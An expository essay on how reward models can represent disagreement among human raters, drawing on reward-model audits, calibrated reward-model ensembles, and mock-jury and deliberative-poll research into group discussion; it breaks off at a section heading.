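If a reward model must use one score for everybody, a developer might hope to correct any bias in that score afterwards by telling the model whose views to apply. *Reward Model Perspectives* tested this as part of an audit of seven open reward models. The audit had each model score every possible answer to 493 survey questions, converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

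The models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Three of the seven models came from the OpenAssistant project, which makes their agreement less surprising.

The method may also have produced part of the pattern. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the percentages come out nearly equal. They then look most like the opinions of a group whose members are spread across the answers, and least like those of a group that mostly agrees, as people with strong political views may do. A model could therefore appear to favour moderates because its scores for the answers barely differ.

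This objection applies less to the audit's test of instructions, which added a description of a group to the prompt or asked the model to answer as a member of it. The instructions made little difference, and models usually matched the group better without them. Most of the data dates from 2024, and newer reward models may follow instructions better. But with the models tested, a developer who wanted the reward to reflect a group's views would have had to include those views in training.

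### Several reward models instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models that disagree about as often as people do. They call the set "pairwise calibrated" if, for every pair of answers, the share of reward models that prefer the first answer equals the share of people who do. Each reward model has a weight, and the error is

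error = average of (weighted share of reward models − share of people)²

If people split 70–30, a single reward model that ranks the popular answer first has an error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Three equally weighted models, two of which prefer that answer, together have an error of 0.001.

A few reward models can be enough for the same reason that a small poll can represent a large country. If a developer picked 25 people at random and built a reward model for each that perfectly copied their choices, the expected error would be the same as that of a 25-person vote, which is at most 0.01 (a typical miss of 10 percentage points) however large the population.

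Developers rarely have enough labels from one person to model that person's choices, so Halpern and colleagues use a method that needs only the share of raters who chose each response. They train one reward model on these shares, then train each later model on the remaining errors, reweighting the models after each addition. The resulting models do not correspond to real people or groups, because many mixtures of opinion could produce the same shares.

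They tested sets of up to eight reward models on four datasets. Sets of just two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single reward model could achieve, even one that always picked the majority's choice. The improvement levelled off at about six models.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. Take any reward model, add a second that ranks everything in the opposite order, and weight them equally. This set splits 50–50 on every pair and contains no information about people's preferences. If the majority's share on a pair is m, its error is (m − 0.5)², while the best single model's error is (1 − m)². The first is smaller whenever m is below 75%, and because the difference between them is exactly m − 0.75, the same threshold applies to a dataset's average:

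| Dataset | Average majority | Would the uninformative set beat the best single model? |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | Yes |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | Yes, narrowly |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | No |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | No |

The last two datasets are therefore the more convincing tests. PersonalLLM uses scores from AI models instead of human raters, so the best evidence about people comes from TL;DR, a dataset of 3,217 pairs of summaries. The reward models trained on TL;DR were also the most similar to each other.

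A single Bradley-Terry model could also express a 70–30 split through the gap between its scores. Halpern and colleagues count only which answer scores higher, arguing that the ranking largely determines what a language model learns. But the size of the gap also affects what it learns when training includes a drift penalty, so the comparison understates how well a single reward model can represent disagreement.

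A calibrated set of reward models still reflects how many people hold a view but not how much they care about it. It could also include a reward model that reflects views nearly everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the most extreme models with a limited loss of calibration, but the developer then has to decide how unusual a view must be before excluding it.

### Adding a measure of spread

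A developer can train one reward model, instead of several, to predict both an answer's average rating and how much people's ratings will vary. When Zhang and colleagues did this, accuracy on MultiPref stayed at 66%, and the model picked out the contested pair 62% of the time, up from 44–46%. For HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 reached 65%.

Fang and colleagues point out a difficulty with learning the spread from preference labels alone. If ratings follow bell curves, the probability that someone prefers answer 1 is

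P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

Here m is an answer's average, s is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, P is 76%. Doubling all the averages and standard deviations also gives 76%, so the labels can't show which set of values is right.

Their solution is to collect two further judgments of each answer: whether it passes a low standard of quality and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1. If 84% of people think an answer passes the low standard and 50% think it passes the high one, its average must be 1 and its spread 1. If the figures for another answer are 69% and 50%, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2, which means it is more divisive.

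With these extra labels, the MultiPref model's accuracy on RewardBench rose to between 78% and 82%, depending on the labels' source. But on PPE-P, one version scored 58.2%, below the 59.3% of the ordinary model trained on shares. When the researchers used the reward model to choose the best of several answers, they got better results by penalising answers with a large spread.

These results are hard to interpret because the extra labels came from an existing reward model or from the language model DeepSeek-V4, not from the human raters. The reward models used for comparison were trained without these labels, so the gain may come from a stronger model's information about quality rather than from a better account of disagreement. Training an ordinary reward model with the same extra labels would show how much the spread contributes. If the human panel made the two judgments, the spread would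 measure that panel's disagreement.

### When the model has to give one answer

One objection to all these methods is that a chatbot usually gives each user one answer, so somebody eventually has to settle the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use a set of reward models once a separate language model has been trained on each. The system can collect an answer from every language model and either show the user several or combine them into one. It can choose the language model that best fits the user's stated preferences. Or it can pick one at random, in proportion to the weights, so that answers vary across conversations.

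Each option suits only some prompts. Random choice works well for stories but poorly for factual questions. If four raters in five prefer the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa as South Africa's president, one user in five would get the answer that names Jacob Zuma. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, though they warn that apparently neutral wording can be biased too.

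A model that predicts disagreement could also ask the user what they want, which is often sensible when raters disagreed because the prompt was vague. Current tests may discourage this. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts that their reward model rated most divisive in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as the judge. A chatbot had asked for clarification in six cases and lost in five of them. Where some chatbots had complied with a contested request and others had refused, the judge always preferred those that complied. A developer who relied on such a benchmark could conclude that majority labels work better only because the judge penalises the alternatives.

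Someone must choose how to handle conflicting ratings, as the objection says, but that choice can wait until after labelling. A developer who has kept the individual ratings can still follow the majority on one kind of prompt, defer to experts on another and offer a choice of answers on a third. If the developer had kept only the majority's choice, they would have to pay for the ratings again.

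## Mock juries and other small-group experiments

Averaging and voting combine the labels of people who may never have spoken to each other. Much of the evidence on the effects of discussion comes from mock juries, in which volunteers watch or read about a trial and then try to agree on a verdict. Researchers can decide who sits on each jury, how it votes and whether members record a private opinion first. They usually can't tell which verdict was right, so most of these experiments measure the quality of the discussion or how much it changed people's opinions.

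### Racially mixed juries

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) formed 29 six-person juries in Michigan, mostly from people who had reported for jury duty. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White members and two Black members. Each jury watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. The jurors voted privately and then had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

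| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in length (p = 0.07). Closely divided juries tend to talk for longer, and the all-White juries were more closely divided. Once Sommers adjusted for this, the difference in length became significant too (p = 0.03).

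Mixed juries deliberated longer, which can explain why they raised more facts, since they raised about 0.60 per minute and all-White juries about 0.67. But the extra time can't explain why they made fewer errors. The lower error count is the experiment's best evidence that mixed juries did better work, because the researchers could check each statement against the video. The people who counted the errors could see each jury's composition, though they didn't know what Sommers expected to find.

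White jurors account for most of the difference in facts and errors between mixed and all-White juries. They raised 5.3 new facts and made 0.7 errors each on mixed juries, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 errors on all-White ones. Black jurors raised 4.7 new facts each. White jurors also seem to have been more willing to discuss racism on mixed juries. Racism came up on five all-White juries, and each time another member objected that it was irrelevant. It came up on nine mixed juries, and members objected only twice.

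White jurors' opinions differed between all-White and mixed juries even before they discussed the case. In the private vote, 51% of White jurors on all-White juries favoured conviction, compared with 34% of those on mixed juries and 23% of Black jurors. The jurors had already been sitting around a table and could see who else was there. Sommers suggests that the presence of Black jurors reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, which made them study the evidence more carefully. He didn't measure concern about prejudice, and says the White jurors may instead have wanted to fit in or win approval.

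Raters of AI answers usually work alone, so a developer who recruits a diverse pool should not expect this effect. It might appear if raters knew who else was on their panel or expected to defend their labels to them. The experiment also doesn't show that the more lenient votes were more accurate. Sommers could not compare verdicts either, because only one of the 29 juries convicted the defendant, while 16 acquitted him and 12 could not agree.

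### What later jury experiments found

Peter-Hagene (2019), in *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation*, placed two confederates, people secretly working with the researcher, on six-person juries whose other members were White. The confederates were either both Black or both White, and the defendant was either Black or White. Jurors on mixed juries discussed more case facts than those on all-White juries when the defendant was Black, but the difference was not significant when he was White.

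The experiment therefore replicated Sommers's finding about facts, but only for a Black defendant. Votes did not follow the same pattern. Jurors were less likely to convict the Black defendant than the White one, both before and after discussion, whatever the jury's composition. All-White juries discussed fewer facts when the defendant was Black, so adding Black members may have corrected a lack of effort in those cases more than it improved discussion in general.

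Amanda Bergold and Margaret Kovera tested whether better discussion leads to better verdicts. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Bergold describes how 433 Black and White adults saw either a strong or a weak case against a defendant. Racially mixed juries did more advanced analysis of the evidence, for instance by pointing out contradictions and not just repeating testimony. But they were no better at telling the strong case from the weak one, because juries of every kind reached verdicts that matched the evidence. This left little room for improvement, so a harder case might have shown a benefit.

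Their second experiment used 329 students and a game with Monopoly money that made some of them feel richer and more powerful. Juries that mixed "rich" and "poor" students also reasoned at a higher level than juries made up of only one group. The game had just created these differences, so they could not have given the students different life experiences to draw on. This supports the idea that people prepare or argue more carefully in visibly mixed groups. *Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations*, a doctoral thesis on the research (Bergold, 2017), reports that the mixed juries were also more likely to acquit than the all-"poor" ones.

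The finding that has held up best is that mixed juries discuss the evidence more thoroughly, at least when race bears on the case. For reward modelling, this supports using mixed groups to look for errors or hidden harms in an answer. It is much weaker evidence that these groups would make a better final choice between two answers.

### Voting rules and who gets to speak

A group's voting rule affects how long it talks and whose views it hears. In a 1983 study of mock juries, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington compared juries that had to be unanimous with juries that needed only a large majority. As Hedden reports, the unanimous juries deliberated longer, took more ballots and evaluated the evidence more thoroughly. Their members were also more satisfied with the verdict.

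In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) randomly assigned 470 people to 94 five-person groups, varying both the number of women, from zero to five, and whether the group had to decide unanimously or by majority. Each group had to choose the fairest way to redistribute income, and its choice would apply to money the members were about to earn. If everyone spoke equally, each person would account for 20% of the talking time.

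| Women in the group | Each woman's share, majority rule | Each man's share, majority rule | Each woman's share, unanimity | Each man's share, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke much less than the men in her group, but groups with four women had no significant gap. Under unanimity, the average woman's share of the speaking time barely changed with the number of women, while a lone man took 29%. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that unanimity helps whichever sex is outnumbered, because the group needs every vote. This explanation doesn't fit the majority-rule groups with three women well, since women outnumbered men there and still spoke far less. Each combination of gender makeup and voting rule had only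 six to ten groups, so that result could be due to chance.

After the discussion, each member privately voted for the most influential person in the group, and people who had spoken more tended to get more votes. In the researchers' statistical model, someone who took 25% of the talking time got about 1.8 times as many votes as someone who took 15%. This doesn't prove that talking creates influence, because people may also talk more when others already listen to them.

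The gender makeup of a group also affected what people talked about. In *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert counted references to children, families, the poor and the needy in the same discussions, because surveys show that women give these subjects higher priority than men do. Under majority rule, women used about 6 such words per thousand when they were outnumbered and 15 when they were the majority. Under unanimity, they used about 11 in both cases.

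The evidence that this talk changed the groups' decisions is less clear. Across all the mixed-sex groups, those that talked more about care and less about taxes and salaries tended to set a higher minimum income. But a separate analysis of the groups that used majority rule compared this minimum with the balance of women's own talk. When women were outnumbered, each one-point rise in their ratio of care words to financial words went with a minimum income about $2,700 lower. When women were the majority, it went with one about $400 lower, which is close to no effect. (Both figures are for groups without a liberal majority.)

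A developer who adds one person from an underrepresented group to a panel and then lets the majority decide may therefore hear little from that person. Requiring unanimity could get them to speak more, but it also puts more pressure on them to give in at the end. The experiment included only White, non-Hispanic participants, so it didn't test whether the voting rule has the same effect on racial minorities.

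### When discussion pushes a group further

Group polarisation, in which discussion makes a group more extreme, is easiest to see when juries choose a number. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman asked mock jurors to read summaries of civil trials and decide how much the defendant should pay in punitive damages, an extra sum meant as punishment. According to Hedden, the juries' awards were systematically higher than the amounts their members had favoured beforehand. In 27% of juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest amount any member had originally wanted.

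An average of the members' opinions can't exceed the highest opinion, and can equal it only if everyone agrees, so the discussion must have changed some people's views of what was appropriate. Discussion also made awards less predictable. The juries' final awards varied more than the averages or medians of their members' earlier figures, so the choice of jury made a bigger difference after discussion than before.

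Dollar awards have no upper limit, which Hedden acknowledges may explain much of the extra variation. Raters normally score AI answers on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 for harm, which limits how far discussion can move their scores. But discussion could still turn several 4s into 5s, or a slight preference into a strong one.

A common explanation for polarisation is that the side with more supporters also supplies more of the arguments. Shared mistakes can grow in the same way. Hedden cites evidence that juries tend to amplify their members' bias when misleading pretrial publicity has implicated the defendant.

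However, a gap can widen after discussion without discussion being the cause. In *Race, witness credibility, and jury deliberation in a simulated drug trafficking trial* (2021), 822 people on 144 mock juries watched a trial with either a Black or a White defendant. The odds that a juror would convict before discussion were 1.54 times as high for the White defendant as for the Black defendant, and the odds that a jury would convict after discussion were 2.91 times as high.

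Simple vote-counting would also have widened this gap. Suppose that 50% of jurors would convict the Black defendant and 61% the White one, which gives roughly the same odds ratio as the jurors' private votes. Five-person juries deciding by majority vote, without discussion, would then convict the two defendants 50% and 70% of the time, an odds ratio of about 2.3. To measure the effect of discussion, researchers need to compare juries' verdicts with the verdicts that the same jurors' private votes would have produced.

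Discussion may also change private opinions more than it changes the group's decision. *The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed 449 mock juries that had decided on punitive damages. The number of people of colour on a jury affected its members' private opinions, even after accounting for other characteristics. It had less effect on the verdicts, because dissenters of colour had less influence than White dissenters. Including people of colour on a panel therefore doesn't guarantee that the shared label will reflect their views, even when the panel must be unanimous. A developer could preserve more of their influence by collecting a private label from each person after the discussion.

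Collecting the private opinions that these comparisons need could itself affect the discussion. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington distinguished "evidence-driven" juries, which review the evidence before they vote, from "verdict-driven" ones, which vote first and then argue for each side. A developer who asks for a label before discussion might push a panel towards the verdict-driven pattern. In their 2023 appendix, Karpowitz and colleagues say that research on early straw polls is inconsistent and that the effects depend heavily on circumstances. Keeping the first label private at least avoids making raters defend a position they have announced.

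### Reconvening the same jury

If discussion leads similar groups to different decisions, the same group might also contradict itself. This is difficult to test because people who recognise one another can repeat what they decided last time. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) ran juries online and changed the names under which members saw each other. This let them reconvene the same people on a similar case without the jurors realising that they had already deliberated together.

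The juries were as consistent as individuals, which counts against Hedden's expectation that discussion makes verdicts less predictable. But they were consistent partly because of group polarisation, with consensus forming as the initial majority's opinions hardened. Combining the members' views without discussion reduced consistency.

The last result seems odd, since combining opinions usually reduces noise, but a close split could explain it. Suppose three of a jury's five members lean towards removing a post, two lean towards keeping it, and each gives their usual answer 90% of the time. Any one member will give the same answer on two occasions 82% of the time, but the majority will do so only 65% of the time, because one person's change of mind can reverse its decision. If discussion first persuades all five to lean towards removing the post, the majority will give the same answer 98%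 of the time.

The example also shows why consistency is a poor measure of quality. Another jury with three members on the other side could decide just as consistently to keep the post. Both findings can be true because Schkade and his colleagues compared different juries on the same case, while Hu and colleagues compared the same jury on similar cases. A developer who used one panel for a whole dataset might get very consistent labels that a second panel would have reversed. The developer could detect this by giving some items to two separate panels, but not by reconvening the same panel.

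### Discussion with help from AI

Language models can now take part in a live conversation, so a developer could use one to run many small discussions cheaply. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested this with 879 people in groups of three. Each group had three five-minute text chats about how to divide money among three charities, with different charities each time. The groups helped decide how to donate a real $7,200, and those whose members agreed more had more influence.

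One experiment compared three language models as facilitators. The other compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. In one style, the facilitator relied on summaries, and in the other, it looked for specific problems, such as members who agreed too quickly. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha before and after each discussion.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred it, mainly because they felt it was more inclusive, although the transcripts showed no improvement in how equally people took part. Facilitators also shifted the share that groups gave to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This analysis was exploratory, so the shifts need confirmation. If they are real, a language model that moderates a panel of raters could influence the labels without anyone noticing, and asking the raters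 whether the process felt fair would not reveal this.

Another option is to use AI before the discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

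The researchers used a language model to score each message on qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had reflected in writing. If the scores followed bell curves, the average chatbot group would have done better than about 62% of the video groups. Most of the benefit came from groups whose members disagreed about the policy.

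The language model Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge. People may have picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing, and the judge could then have given that phrasing higher scores. The researchers compared Gemma 4's scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages. These checks make a large error less likely but don't rule out a small bias of this kind. The researchers also didn't measure whether anyone reached a more accurate conclusion.

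The chatbot affected when people revised their opinions. Those who used it tended to do so during the reflection, while the others did so during the group discussion. If every rater on a panel first talks to the same chatbot, it may therefore influence all of them before they talk to each other.

### Should juries deliberate at all?

Hedden argues against free discussion partly on the grounds that jurors who talk lose the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. He also argues that, as in science, independent tests support a conclusion better than tests that influence one another. Finally, he cites the evidence that discussion can amplify errors and make awards less predictable.

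Hedden argues that jurors who never speak to each other can be independent in how they interpret a trial, even though they have all seen the same one. If they are, the majority of a large jury will tend towards the verdict that the evidence supports, which is what the law asks jurors to decide. This argument applies less well to AI answers, where a rater often ought to look for evidence that the answer leaves out.

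*Independence Revisited*, a chapter on Condorcet's theorem, also points out that people's judgments may not be independent even if they don't talk, and that discussion doesn't always make them dependent. For example, the private votes of Sommers's jurors depended on who was sitting near them.

Defenders of deliberation can also cite the finding that juries examine the evidence more thoroughly when they have to be unanimous. Hedden considers this argument circular because it justifies discussion as a way to reach unanimity, which juries could rarely do without talking, and then justifies requiring unanimity because it improves discussion. He also notes that the experiments compared one kind of deliberating jury with another. The same is true of Sommers's comparison of mixed and all-White juries, so neither result shows that juries that deliberate do better than juries that only vote.

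Hedden admits that only experiments can settle whether discussion improves jurors' judgment by enough to make up for their lost independence. One of the few direct comparisons is *The Atkins conundrum*, in which 209 people on 40 mock juries judged whether a person had an intellectual disability. Juries that deliberated were more convinced of the disability than those that didn't, and discussion made people less likely to endorse stereotypes. This is a counterexample to the claim that discussion amplifies bias, but it doesn't show which juries were right.

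Real courts could supply better evidence. In *Publicity and Secrecy in Juries*, Elster writes that classical Athens forbade jurors to discuss cases and had them vote in secret, and that Brazil does the same today, although Hedden writes that he knows of no jurisdiction whose juries do not deliberate. Even in such courts, researchers would struggle to find cases in which they knew the truth independently of the verdict.

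Developers of reward models have an advantage here because they can test discussion on items with known answers. They could plant errors in a set of AI answers, then compare a panel's labels after discussion with the majority of its members' private labels beforehand. Questions of taste or values have no such answer key, so a changed label could mean that people had learned something or that they had given in.

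### One long case or thousands of short ones

A jury decides one case, while a panel of raters may have to judge thousands of answers. Sommers's six-person juries talked for about 45 minutes on average, or 4.5 person-hours per verdict. At two minutes per item, raters working alone could produce about 135 labels in that time. For ordinary items, discussion would have to make a label much more valuable to justify the extra time.

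Discussion may also help less when the items are short. Jurors have to remember testimony, so they can remind one another of forgotten facts and correct one another's mistakes, but a rater comparing two paragraphs can reread them. Judging a long research report or a large piece of software is more like judging a trial, because a single rater is unlikely to notice everything that matters.

An ordinary jury disbands after one case, so its habits affect only one verdict. But if the same few raters discuss thousands of items together, an opinion they settle on early could affect every later label of the same kind, and collecting more labels from them would not cancel it out.

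Raters could instead discuss the rules they will apply, then label the items separately. The groups in Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker's experiment did something similar when they chose one principle of redistribution that would apply to everyone's earnings. An hour spent deciding when an answer should include a warning could improve thousands of labels. But if discussion led a group to adopt an extreme rule, that mistake would affect just as many labels, so it would make sense to have several groups draft rules separately and compare them before anyone starts labelling.

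## Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls are public consultations that give participants balanced reading, trained moderators, experts to question and several days to think, whereas mock jurors usually have only the case, one another and an hour or so. These polls have changed participants' opinions considerably, with little sign of group polarisation. But participants consider policies, so the results apply more directly to the rules that raters follow than to labels on individual answers.

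### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and survey its opinions.
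2. They give participants a briefing with the best arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks it for balance.
3. They assign participants at random to small groups. Moderators, trained to hide their own opinions, try to get each group to consider the arguments on both sides.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
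5. Participants answer the original survey again in private. The groups never vote or try to reach a consensus.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

Citizens' assemblies also begin with random selection and a period of learning, but their members write joint recommendations. An assembly in British Columbia had about 160 members and met over successive weekends. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes using assemblies to decide whether companies may use people's data to train AI models, and on what conditions.

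A deliberative poll would give a developer many private opinions, which it can keep as separate labels, while a citizens' assembly would produce a text that could guide raters. Unless the assembly also publishes its votes, the text may not show how many members had doubts.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters met in Dallas over a long weekend for an event called America in One Room. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and all but three stayed to the end. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions over about the same period and hardly changed its views.

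Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, with most Democrats on one side, most Republicans on the other, and at least 15% of each party at its own end of the scale. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26. The change was statistically significant compared with the control group on 20, including one proposal that both parties ended up supporting.

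| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
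| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On all five of these proposals, the two parties moved in the same direction, and the gap usually narrowed because one party moved further. In a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, average support for admitting fewer refugees would have fallen from 5.2 to 3.6. Discussion can therefore bring opposing groups closer and also give an evenly divided panel a clear preference.

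Participants generally became more sympathetic to immigrants and more cautious about expensive economic programmes. The arguments on those sides may have been stronger, or the briefing or the experts may have favoured them slightly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because all groups used the same materials. A developer who briefs raters before a discussion has the same problem, and could test for it by giving different groups briefings written by different people.

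Fishkin and colleagues expected the parties to converge, partly because partisans arrive having heard mostly one side. They also cite research showing that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others. Raters who work alone seldom have to justify theirs.

People who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 polarised proposals. Some of this was inevitable, because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards. But that was also true of people at 0 and 10 in the control group, and the difference between the groups was significant on all 26. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

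Participants also rated the other party more warmly on a "feeling thermometer", by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. Some of the weekend's effects later faded, although *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that participants still voted differently from the control group about a year later. A developer who collected labels at the end of such a weekend might record some opinions that the raters would not hold for long.

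### Whether reading alone would have been enough

America in One Room can't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. *Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) investigated this in a smaller poll of about 130 people in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new commercial developments.

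Everyone received a briefing on both issues. The researchers then randomly chose half the groups to discuss the airport first and half to discuss revenue sharing first. They surveyed everyone between the two sessions, when each participant had discussed only one of the issues.

People who discussed revenue sharing changed their opinions about it substantially, while those who only received the briefing did not. Discussing the airport had only a slight effect. Participants probably already knew more about the airport, because the area's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on it in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL.

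Two issues are too few to establish that familiarity made the difference. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* cites data from seven deliberative polls in which opinion also moved less when participants knew more beforehand (a correlation of −0.61). But with seven polls, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

If the finding carries over to raters, longer written instructions may have little effect on how they judge unfamiliar questions unless they can also discuss those questions. However, participants in New Haven questioned experts as well as talking in small groups, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have changed their minds as much by talking only to one another.

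Deliberative polls can also affect how well people's rankings can be combined into one. Suppose three raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match the majority on all three pairs, because A would need to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Three raters can't produce such a cycle if the answers lie on a line, for instance from least to most cautious, and each rater likes answers less the further they are from that rater's favourite. Political scientists call such rankings single-peaked, and measure how close a group comes to this pattern by the largest share of its members whose rankings fit the same line. Across 13 issues in deliberative polls, this share rose by an average of 10 percentage points.

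People whose rankings are single-peaked can still disagree about the best answer, but they agree on what distinguishes the options. Discussion might therefore make a panel's preferences easier for a single reward model to represent, even if it doesn't produce a consensus. However, the evidence comes from rankings of a few policy options. AI answers may be harder to place on one line because they often differ in accuracy, length and tone at once.

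### Like-minded groups in Colorado

Discussion had a different effect in a study of 63 people in Colorado (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*). Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives became more conservative.

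Sunstein attributes group polarisation partly to a one-sided supply of arguments, as in juries, and partly to people adjusting their views as they compare themselves with other group members. Fishkin and colleagues reply that deliberative polls weaken both causes. Random assignment, moderators and the briefing expose people to arguments from both sides, and the private final survey reduces the pressure to agree.

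Results from 21 deliberative polls support this reply. They include 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, and cover 139 issues in several countries, giving 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. Researchers looked for three possible side effects of discussion, with opinions measured from 0 to 1:

| Side effect | Definition | Share of cases | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | Opinions in the group become less spread out | 59.5% | Standard deviation fell by 0.013 |
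| Polarisation | The group's average moves towards the end of the scale it already leaned to | 45.4% | 0.022 in the opposite direction |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards the initial view of its male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7–48.5% | Between 0.015 away and 0.008 towards |

If discussion had no tendency in either direction, each effect would occur in about half the cases. A typical individual's answer moved by 0.20, so people did change their opinions even though the averages are small.

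The domination result is encouraging for mixed panels, given the evidence that women can speak much less when men outnumber them. But it measures only where the group's opinion ended up, so it doesn't show that everyone had an equal say.

The measure of polarisation has weaknesses that could hide a small effect. It treats any move across the midpoint as moderation, so a group whose average fell from 0.51 to 0.10 would count as much more moderate. Random variation in the first survey also biases the test, because a group that looks unusually extreme by chance will tend to look more moderate later, even if discussion has no effect. But these weaknesses probably couldn't hide a shift as consistent as the one in Colorado.

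Averages can also hide changes within a group. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports evidence that opinion change after deliberation is related to which well-reasoned arguments people adopt, and suggests that standard measures of polarisation can miss these changes.

Deliberative polls mix people with different views, which is the most obvious reason for the contrast with Colorado. They also provide moderators and a balanced briefing, and do not ask groups to agree, so the comparison can't show how much each feature matters. Researchers have to vary one feature at a time to find out, for example by giving like-minded groups the same moderators and briefing as mixed ones.

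Developers who want to learn what different communities think might convene a separate panel for each one and let its members talk before they label. Those conditions would be closer to the ones in Colorado, and the labels could exaggerate the differences between communities. Putting members of different communities on the same panel might prevent this.

### A deliberative poll about chatbots

In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll called the Meta Community Forum on Generative AI. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses results from the forum's 393 participants in the United States. The poll's topics included how much chatbots should seem like humans, how predictable their answers should be and which sources they should use.

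Many of the proposals resemble rules that a developer might give to raters. For example, *DeliberationBench* lists proposals on whether chatbots should be inoffensive by default and whether one with a comic personality may say things that some people find offensive. Another proposal would have chatbots present the views of organisations in the user's country, unless those views conflict with fundamental human rights.

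Discussion brought participants' opinions only slightly closer together. The standard deviation fell by an average of 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer who held a similar forum to write rules for raters should therefore expect most of the disagreement to remain.

In the forum, people could express conditions that a preference label can't record. Someone could say that chatbots should be predictable by default but that users should be able to change that setting. If the same person had to choose between a predictable answer and a surprising one, the label would record only the choice. Deliberation about rules might therefore reveal a compromise that raters could not express by comparing answers.

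### Using deliberative polls to judge chatbots

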